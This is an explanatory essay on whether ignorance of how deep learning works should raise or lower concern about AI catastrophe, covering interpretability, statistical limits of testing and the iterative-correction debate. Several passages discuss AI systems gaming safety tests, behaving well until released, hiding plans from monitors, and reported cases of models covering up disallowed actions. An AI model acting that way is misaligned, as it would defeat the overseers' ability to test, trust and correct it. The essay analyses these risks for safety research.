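# Whether ignorance of deep learning mechanisms should raise or lower concern about AI risk

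## What is not understood about deep learning, and what the dispute is about

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including large language models. Engineers set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing out the steps it follows. Afterwards, they cannot explain in detail how those numbers produce the system's behaviour. This is usually called opacity. Few people in the field deny it, but there is disagreement about what it implies for the risks of AI.

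Some people argue that concern about AI should rise because nobody can vouch for the safety of a machine that nobody understands. Others argue from the same premise that concern should fall, because without that understanding nobody can confidently forecast a catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). Whether either conclusion follows depends on what is unknown and on what "concern" means.

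### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Deep opacity in AI*, by the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025), follows the convention of calling a network deep if it has more than one layer between input and output.

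Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. In the case of a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The program then looks up the word that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that word. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 a loss of about 0.7. Calculus supplies a slope for every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The program moves each weight a small step downhill,

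new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

and goes on to the next stretch of text. This procedure, gradient descent, runs over trillions of words. Later stages of training use a similar loop with a different score. In reinforcement learning, people or programs grade whole results, and the adjustments make well-graded results more probable. Müller's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which had the target of winning but got no verdict on individual moves.

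Nobody decides what a particular weight is for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that designers choose the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and that the network's mechanisms emerge from these. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but no line of code explains why a language model picks one word over another when summarising a financial document. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the designer to a gardener who picks the species and sets up the trellis but doesn't decide where each branch goes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, that designers specify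 how models learn, "but not what they learn".

The builders of a deep learning system can read every weight and replay every multiplication, but they lack mechanistic understanding, which is knowledge of the internal steps good enough to predict what the system will do in new cases. Müller distinguishes this from the case of a bank customer who is refused a credit card without being told why, where the bank could find out the reason but does not share it. Müller also describes a "deep" opacity that no expert could remove, however hard they tried. The dispute about AI risk is mostly about things that experts themselves do not know now. Whether they could learn them matters a good deal, because ignorance is a reason to do research, and perhaps to wait for it, only if research can reduce that ignorance.

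Amodei calls the lack of understanding of deep learning essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He adds in a footnote that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the developing brain. The two remarks are compatible because most of these systems are not products that a company designs and sells. The footnote's examples do show that people can know something about a system without understanding it in detail.

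### Four things that may be unknown

The claim that nobody understands deep learning can mean several things. One is that nobody knows why training generalises, that is, why a network fitted to one set of examples also does well on new ones. A large network has room to memorise much of its training data, and a vast number of weight settings fit that data about equally well. Some of those settings would fail on new data, yet gradient descent tends to find ones that work. Researchers have partial explanations but no settled theory. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, the pseudonymous essayist CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to explain how gradient descent produces circuits, the working structures that researchers find inside trained networks, but came to think that the field lacks something more basic, a clear notion of what counts as a computation inside a network.

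Or it can mean that nobody knows how a given model computes a given answer. Interpretability research, which tries to understand the mechanisms inside trained networks, works on this problem most directly.

Researchers also don't know how a model will behave in situations unlike those in which its builders trained and tested it, a difference engineers call distribution shift. A language model accepts any text, so testers see only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a commentary on recent interpretability work, returns to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that helped found the field. One reason they gave for their work was that creators and users routinely discover a model's capabilities, some of them harmful, even years after its training.

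Perhaps nobody knows what later, stronger systems will be like, either. They will be different networks, built by modified methods, and what is true of one generation may not hold for the next. For example, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

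Having one of these kinds of knowledge does little to settle the others. For example, a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers Austin. Anthropic's researchers traced how one model does this. As Amodei describes it, internal activity representing Dallas triggers activity representing Texas, which combines with activity for "capital" to trigger Austin. The researchers therefore know a good part of the mechanism for this question, but they do not know from the trace why training produced a two-step route rather than a stored pairing of Dallas with Austin. The trace also covers only the inputs they used, so they cannot conclude that the model takes the same route when the question appears in the middle of a contract, or when the user insists that the capital is Houston, and next year's model may use a different route altogether.

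It can be possible, however, to predict a model's answers well without knowing how it reaches them. A tester who asked the question about every large American city could predict the model's answers to such questions very well without looking inside it. And a finished theory of generalisation might guarantee that the model makes few errors on average, on questions like those in its training data, without identifying which questions it gets wrong.

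Arguments about AI catastrophe mostly concern future systems in situations that nobody has tested. Most progress in understanding deep learning has been on particular computations in existing models. Applying these findings to future systems requires a further argument that the mechanism, or the method for finding it, will carry over.

### What interpretability can explain in late 2026

Early researchers hoped to read networks one neuron at a time, and they had some success with image models. Amodei describes a neuron that detected cars partly by responding to active wheel detectors below the body of the car. In language models, however, most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by mixing many concepts across the same neurons. Researchers therefore turned to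 sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to split the first network's activity into "features", ideally with one concept each. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make these features a small fraction of the total.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the early interpretability researchers, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples of superposition and that single neurons are mostly legible. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not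 yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons on its most generous measure, and the median neuron in an Anthropic study of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

These figures do not measure progress on a fixed scale, because the models, the tools and the scoring all changed in between. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". Still, Jasmine Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at another company, reached a compatible result on different models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases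 they sampled. For example, one neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated if one looks only at what makes the neuron fire. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

A label for a neuron is useful only if it predicts something. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly lenient. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron with a simulation built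 from its description alone. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its loss by only 2.9%. The team grants that some neurons mix unrelated functions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) was published within weeks as a reply to that last measurement. The study kept the allowance of 2.9% extra loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of standard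 design that the study covered, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

Cammarata's main claim is about what single neurons do, so this does not refute it. But a reader with 286,000 accurate one-line descriptions would still have to work out what those neurons do together, for one token of one text. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons are probably free of superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies can say whether the new methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably transfers.

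Researchers can now say what many parts of a network do and trace some computations from input to output. They can also intervene, as when Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a model, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Some of this work is already useful for safety. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in modified models, but that they usually detect harmful text less well than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it, which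 the model's outward behaviour would not reveal.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a leading model works, or infer from its internals everything it might do. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. They also think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most, such as deception that ordinary testing would miss. Two of the leading research groups have stopped making full understanding their main aim. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift to methods that a team can check on today's models. Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about urgency, so the announcement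 is weak evidence that full understanding is unachievable. Cammarata thinks the prospects for full understanding are better than most of the field had supposed.

### How opacity hides evidence from both sides

Amodei's essay argues that because developers cannot see a model's mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues ends its builders did not intend, and so they struggle to rule it out. For the same reason, they struggle to find definitive evidence that the danger is real. They cannot catch a model in the middle of a deceitful plan without some way of recognising the plan in its internal activity. These difficulties complicate both of the inferences from ignorance. Amodei says that people are left with theoretical arguments, which some find thoroughly compelling and others laughable, and that he sympathises with both reactions.

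A little arithmetic shows why opacity would have this effect. Suppose an inspector has a credence of 20% that some model has a dangerous hidden tendency. (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.) The inspector runs a test that never gives a false alarm, and the model passes. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, the inspector's credence should fall to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

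If the test catches only 10% of them, because it cannot examine what goes on inside, the credence falls only to about 18%. With the same test, a colleague who began at 60% ends at about 57%, and one who began at 1% ends at about 0.9%. The figures are invented, but they support Amodei's suspicion about why the debate is so polarised. A clean result from a test this weak barely changes anyone's credence, so people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand.

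An act of sabotage by an AI system is informative even if its cause is unknown, but a clean record is only weak evidence of safety when nobody understands how the system works. In 2025, Amodei saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. By December 2026, Lindsey could cite notable instances of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. What those incidents imply about stronger systems depends partly on why they happened, which Lindsey's team has been using interpretability to investigate.

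### Belief, action and proof

Concern here means how much attention and precaution a risk deserves. It depends on the probability of the harm, but also on its size and on what anybody can do about it, so it is not the same as a credence. A homeowner who is almost sure that the house will not burn down this year still buys insurance. Astronomers are confident that the sun will one day make the earth uninhabitable, but hardly anyone plans for it.

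Credence in catastrophe and concern about it can therefore change independently. Someone who learns that the reasoning behind a 30% estimate of catastrophe is shaky might cut the estimate to 10% and still hold that a one in ten chance of extinction deserves far more effort than it gets. So it is a mistake to infer from "nobody can forecast catastrophe with confidence" that "there is little to worry about". It is also a mistake to infer from "nobody can show that this system is safe" that "this system will probably cause a catastrophe", because the lack of a proof of safety doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

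The dispute mixes three questions. The first is how probable a catastrophe is, given the evidence and how much of it is missing. The second is what to do, which also depends on the size of the possible losses, the downsides of delay and whether anyone could undo a mistake. The third is who must prove what, and to what standard, before a system goes into use. Societies often answer the third question without settling the first. Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where the law in some places requires lenders to explain their decisions, so opacity alone can keep a model out of use, however accurate it is. Müller observes that the demand for justification is strictest where the stakes are high, as in courts and safety-critical work, and much looser elsewhere. A developer and a regulator might both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and both favour releasing a certain model under close watch,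 yet disagree over whether the developer has to show that the model is safe or the regulator has to show that it is not.

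## Whether a system can be shown to be safe without being understood

The argument that ignorance should raise concern starts from assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will stay within stated limits of harm. It has three steps:

1. To assure a system, people must be able to predict what it will do in cases they have not tried.
2. They can predict this only if they understand how the system works, or if they have tested it on a representative sample of the cases it will meet.
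3. For powerful AI, they have neither.

It follows that nobody can show that powerful AI is safe, but not that it will do great harm. People often conflate the two claims. Jack Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, writes that something very complex is happening inside AI systems "which we can neither fully explain or predict", and finds this inherently scary. But a tester can sometimes predict a model's answers without explaining them, so much depends on what testing can do by itself.

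Even prediction is unnecessary when somebody can check each output before relying on it. The philosopher Eamon Duede gives an example from mathematics in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022). Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was connected with an algebraic property called the signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers measured which inputs mattered most to the network's accuracy, which narrowed their search to three geometric quantities, and from these they formed a conjecture that they could try to prove. Nobody had to understand the network, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what led someone to look for it.

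Duede contrasts this with a network's medical diagnosis that a doctor acts on directly. The network's reasons are then the only reasons for the decision, and nobody can review them. Independent checking therefore covers harms that a reviewer can recognise in time. It helps much less when a system acts on its own over thousands of steps, or when checking the output takes more skill than the reviewer has.

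### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose that testers run a system n times without a failure, that the trials are independent, and that each has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out solves

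(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this bound for small medical studies. The bound is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After ten trials without a failure, the exact bound is 26% and the approximation gives 30%. After a hundred, both are about 3%.

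Drug researchers call the shortcut the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. The researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a population of this kind, so they also added comparison groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that a side effect may exist even if no trial has found it, but also that the rule can overstate how common an unseen side effect is.

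A ceiling that is low enough for a painkiller may not be low enough for an AI system with a great many users. A million clean trials leave a bound of 3 in a million, which would allow 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and three million clean trials would still allow 1,000. If a single failure would be catastrophic, testers have to limit the chance of even one failure in all the system's use. To get that chance below 5% over a billion uses, they would need p to be below about 5 in 100 billion, which takes about 58 billion clean trials. For any large number of uses, the same standard requires about 58 times as many clean trials as uses.

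A clean test record is also much stronger evidence against common failures than against very rare ones. Someone might think it equally likely that a model has no dangerous tendency and that it has one that appears once in a thousand uses. Three million clean trials would make this person practically certain that the tendency is absent. If the suspected tendency appeared once in a billion uses, the same trials would raise their confidence that it is absent only from 50% to about 50.1%.

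### The software-reliability results of 1993

Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem long before deep learning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and asked how anyone could show that a program meets them. They imagined an observer who knows nothing in advance about the failure rate and then watches the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. By their calculation, the observer's probability that it will run for at least t more hours is

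t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only a 10% chance of another nine thousand. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants an even chance of a million must more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long without failure.

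Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year using classical statistics, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for a failure is about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to test data from six programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth, but the fitted trend implied that finding the last bug before the program met its target would take about 340,000 years. Testing first reveals the faults that often cause errors, leaving those that rarely do. Littlewood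 and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

These results have exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system could reach the target in 16 days of testing if it handled one input a month in use but ten a second in tests, although they thought few real systems of this type could be tested so quickly. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depended more on whether the testing equipment and the method of identifying wrong outputs could be trusted. Some readers had supposed that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed numerical limit, but they denied this because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Language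 models seem closer to this situation than to that of a flight computer in 1993, because a company can run a huge number of copies at once but may struggle to tell whether a long piece of work by an AI agent contains subtle sabotage.

People had written the programs in the 1993 papers line by line, so knowing how a program works was not enough to demonstrate such low failure rates either. Mathematical proofs of correctness help, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Engineers can also combine tests, proofs and a developer's record into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. But Littlewood and Strigini reckon in the same paper that a long clean test and a good record together justify only somewhat more confidence than either alone.

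Societies have used software without first demonstrating that it is safe. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance stating that the available methods of predicting software reliability did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". Aviation authorities nevertheless certify aircraft software, largely on evidence of good design practice. Some complex systems also turn out to be very reliable even though nobody showed beforehand that they would be. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The lack of a safety demonstration is therefore weak evidence of danger, although the outage shows that a good record can end suddenly.

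### When use differs from the tests

All of this arithmetic assumes that the tests are a fair sample of use. Suppose that a share s of real use consists of situations unlike any that the testers tried. Then

failure rate in use = (1 − s) × (rate in familiar situations) + s × (rate in new situations).

Testing can bound a system's failure rate only in familiar situations. If one use in a thousand is of a new kind, and nobody knows how the system behaves in such cases, the bound on its overall failure rate cannot fall below one in a thousand, even after a trillion tests without a failure. A bridge that has held 100 tonnes will hold 50, so its engineers can build in a margin for conditions they did not foresee. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software generally allows no such margin, because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress.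 They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

The trials may not be independent, either. Copies of a model share their weights, so a news event or popular instruction that triggers a failure may trigger it in a million conversations on the same afternoon. A billion uses could therefore provide far less evidence than a billion independent trials.

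Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes a further difficulty. Releasing a power-seeking AI system is itself a distribution shift, because it gives the system influence over the world that it lacked during testing. A sufficiently capable system might recognise the difference, and if it had goals that its developers would reject, it could have a reason to behave well until they released it. Planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous, but they don't pose this difficulty because they don't try to look safer than they are. Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised this to more than 10%.

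If a dangerous model recognises every test and always passes, a clean record is just as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The inspector in the earlier example, who initially put the probability that the model was dangerous at 20%, would still put it at 20% after any number of passed tests. The 3/n bound then applies only to the model's behaviour on inputs it treats as tests.

A system can get past a safety test without anything like human cunning. Carlsmith retells a story about Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who wanted to limit how fast his simulated, evolving organisms copied themselves. His program moved each new mutant to an isolated test environment, measured how fast it copied itself and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment. When Ofria randomised the inputs there to make the environment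 harder to recognise, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. Selecting systems by a test favours those that pass it, whether or not they have the property the test was meant to check for.

Testing before release can catch harms that are fairly common, visible when they happen and independent from one user to the next, such as wrong answers or faulty code. It can do little about harms whose triggers are rare or affect many users at once, or about behaviour that begins only after testing ends.

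### How much understanding safety needs

If testing is this limited, understanding seems indispensable. Carlsmith partly agrees, arguing that to make a system safe, people must understand it well enough to predict its behaviour. Engineers can do this for bridges, planes and rockets partly because they design them piece by piece from known physical principles, which let them predict what will happen in a wide range of conditions. They lack this advantage when a training process searches for a network that scores well. The market does not force companies to gain this understanding either, since they can train larger models, and probably sell them, without being able to interpret them.

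But he concedes that understanding comes in many kinds and degrees, and that it is an empirical question how far people made past technologies safe by working from first principles and how far by experiment. So detailed knowledge of mechanisms may not be necessary, and it may not be sufficient either. He writes that mechanistic understanding "isn't the fundamental issue", because even people who had some of it might be unable to predict an agent much more sophisticated than themselves. For example, someone who writes a strong chess program knows every rule by which it selects a move and can foresee that it will play to win, but still cannot foresee its moves.

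The concession is about partial knowledge, such as a list of what each neuron responds to, not about knowledge good enough to predict behaviour in new cases. Knowing what ends a capable agent pursues and which limits it will respect might be more useful than such a list, which need not reveal either even if it is accurate.

People have often made things that worked reliably without being able to explain why. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, mentions that many drugs are effective although nobody knows why, even after extraordinary efforts to find out. Bayer sold aspirin from 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of their efficiency in 1824.

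These cases had features that made up for the missing explanation. The patients in a drug trial resemble those who will take the drug later, and a drug does not act differently because a trial is under way. If the drug harms one patient, the others are no worse off, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Engineers learned from the steam boilers that exploded. Experience can therefore replace explanation where new cases resemble old ones and people can survive the mistakes they learn from.

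Carlsmith thinks advanced AI may fail to meet the second condition. He compares such AI to a laboratory that stores an engineered virus capable of killing almost everyone. Unlike a bridge, the laboratory should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, because an attack is too likely to ignore when the stakes are so high. He adds that a technology that is hard to make safe may not cause many accidents, because people may stop using it, as they would stop flying if planes crashed all the time. He worries about systems that behave well enough to be attractive to use but are still dangerous.

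### Whether training gives control without insight

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that developers can shape a network without being able to explain it. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their case rests on gradient descent, which lets developers adjust every weight in a network directly, whereas parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment. For this reason they called networks "white boxes". They claimed that gradient descent would work even against a secret murderous plan, because it could take apart the circuitry the plan needed and reuse it to improve performance.

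The phrase caused some confusion. Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them, and that interpretability research was closing it slowly. Pope answered in a comment on the post that the argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope wrote that someone who can adjust every weight has better control than someone who can only reward and punish, whether or not they have any idea how the system works. This seems correct as far as it goes, and it means that being unable to explain a system does not by itself show a lack of control over it.

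Byrnes suggested dropping the terms "white box" and "black box" and agreeing on two facts. Developers can read every weight of a language model and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do to a mouse, let alone a person. But it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", whereas an aircraft's designers could explain an odd tilt fairly quickly. (The work on tracing computations suggests that "decades" is too long for simple questions.) Byrnes thought that neither fact should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic without further argument.

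Gradient descent reduces the loss only on the training examples, so it does not directly push against a disposition that would show only in situations absent from training. Pope and Belrose think such a disposition would disappear anyway, because training favours simple solutions and leaves little room for machinery that does not reduce the loss. They may well be right. Their argument does not require knowing how a given network works, but it relies on a claim about why training generalises as it does, and nobody has a settled theory of that.

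The researcher Sam Marks made much the same objection in a comment on Byrnes's post. Marks agreed that access to the weights is a real advantage, but was not confident enough in anyone's understanding of what training favours to treat it as strong evidence. Marks also worried that models with different goals could get the same training score. If a person pressed a thumbs-up button exactly when happy with an answer, a model that cares about the button and a model that cares about the person would score identically, and finer control over the weights would not separate them. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit made models misbehave much more widely, also suggest that precise adjustment can have unintended effects.

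Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to keep learning while in use, as people do, and holds that Pope and Belrose's essay would not apply to them. Developers can reset a language model and repeat an experiment exactly, but a system that changes its own weights as it works may come to differ from the version they tested, which leaves the earlier results open to question. Belrose replied that developers could include such learning in their experiments, interrupt a system's reasoning or return it to an earlier state, and that the argument holds for any system they train by adjusting its weights directly. These measures would give developers many more chances to notice a change, though they could still test only a sample of the situations in which the system might learn.

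Gradient training can address misbehaviour that appears during training and that the graders recognise. Its effect on other misbehaviour depends on how what the system learned generalises.

### Correcting problems as they appear

People have made most technologies safe by releasing a version, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in the next. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that this worked for cars, planes and electricity and is working for AI. They say OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company deployed them, observed problems and patched them, without a general solution to alignment.

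Their essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that engineers can test their ideas only before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and resist correction, but the ideas have to work afterward, "on the first try". In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Soares compares this with Newtonian mechanics, which had enormous empirical support and still failed at high energies. Scientists could observe that failure and revise the theory, but if a first theory of AI behavior fails once AI systems can overpower people, there may be nobody left to revise it.

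Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line between before and after. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a middle range, like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which could not take over the world. Problems would appear during that time, while people could still correct them. They add that genetically enhancing human intelligence over many generations might eventually produce a group able to defeat everyone else, yet nobody would say there had been only one try at making the process safe.

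The possibility of a system too strong to stop does not by itself mean that engineers get only "one try". If capability grows in small steps, they get many tries at slightly weaker systems. But those tries help only if a fault appears before it becomes fatal. A system that would take control if it could, and that can tell it would fail for now, has a reason to behave well until it could succeed. Even a gradual approach could then end in a first failure that nobody can correct.

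Such restraint takes good judgement, however, and weaker systems will probably misjudge. The attempts to cover up disallowed actions that Lindsey cited in December 2026 are visible failures of intermediate systems that researchers can study, and they are the sort of warning Barnett and colleagues expect. Carlsmith expects systems with bad ends to make fewer revealing mistakes as they get better at anticipating consequences, but he notes that people may also get better at detecting those mistakes. Much of the disagreement about iteration is over whether systems will get better at avoiding such mistakes faster than people get better at detecting them.

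Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and describe evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. They also give a formula for how much to trust a method based on its past successes. After n successes in n comparable projects, someone who began in complete ignorance should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would leave about an 8% chance of failure. Few people begin in complete ignorance, and a much stronger model is not really comparable with its predecessors, so the formula is only a rough guide to how little a few successes can prove.

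Pope and Belrose hope that each generation of controllable AI systems will help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Byrnes's post, accepts that this could continue indefinitely if each generation can ensure its successor is aligned in a fairly strong sense. If overseers can only prevent a generation from causing a catastrophe while they use it, the process may fail when the work becomes too hard for people to check.

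Releasing a system and correcting it afterwards can therefore address harms that people notice, survive and can trace to a cause, such as flattery of users and cheating on graded tasks. Barnett and colleagues consider harms with such precedents the most plausible future risks. This method does not work when the first failure prevents a second attempt.

### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

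In 2025, Nanda did not expect either interpretability or behavioural tests to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, short of a major breakthrough. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once accepted the argument for relying on interpretability, which is that a deceptive system could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear but would presumably find it much harder to fake its internal activity. He came to think that people who make this argument are strict about the faults of behavioural tests and lenient about those of interpretability. The tools for reading networks have errors too, and he thought it implausible in general that anyone could be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

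One of Nanda's reasons was superposition, which the neuron studies of late 2026 make look less serious, but his broader point still holds. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested captured much, but not all, of what strongly active neurons do, and an overseer who wants to rule out a hidden plan also has to worry about the rest. The overseer could find a plan with a single success but would need close to complete coverage to show that there is none. Still, Nanda's argument is a forecast about research, and he said he could not reason well about what very large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

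His advice was to combine imperfect methods. Overseers can read a model's written reasoning, put the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate, offer a model fake opportunities to misbehave, and use interpretability as an additional check. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail in the same cases. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous plans. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one plan in a thousand. But if 5% of dangerous plans are of a kind that defeats every check, all three will miss at least 50 in a thousand.

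Software engineers had hoped for the same gain from having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, this improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could justify assuming independence at the reliability levels required for life-critical systems. A deceptive AI could make the problem worse, since it might look for the cases that all the checks miss.

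Engineers can also make safety depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. AI developers can similarly restrict a model's access, require human approval for irreversible actions, and keep the means to shut the model down. These restrictions do not require anyone to understand the model, but they cover only harms that have to pass through something people control. They cover less as developers give systems wider access to make them more useful, and Carlsmith points out that they would have to keep pace with the systems' abilities.

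## Whether ignorance makes a bad outcome the default

If nobody can show that a powerful AI system is safe, a catastrophe is possible. Some people think this ignorance makes one likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk and campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, calls human extinction "the default outcome" in *The Problem*. Its research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

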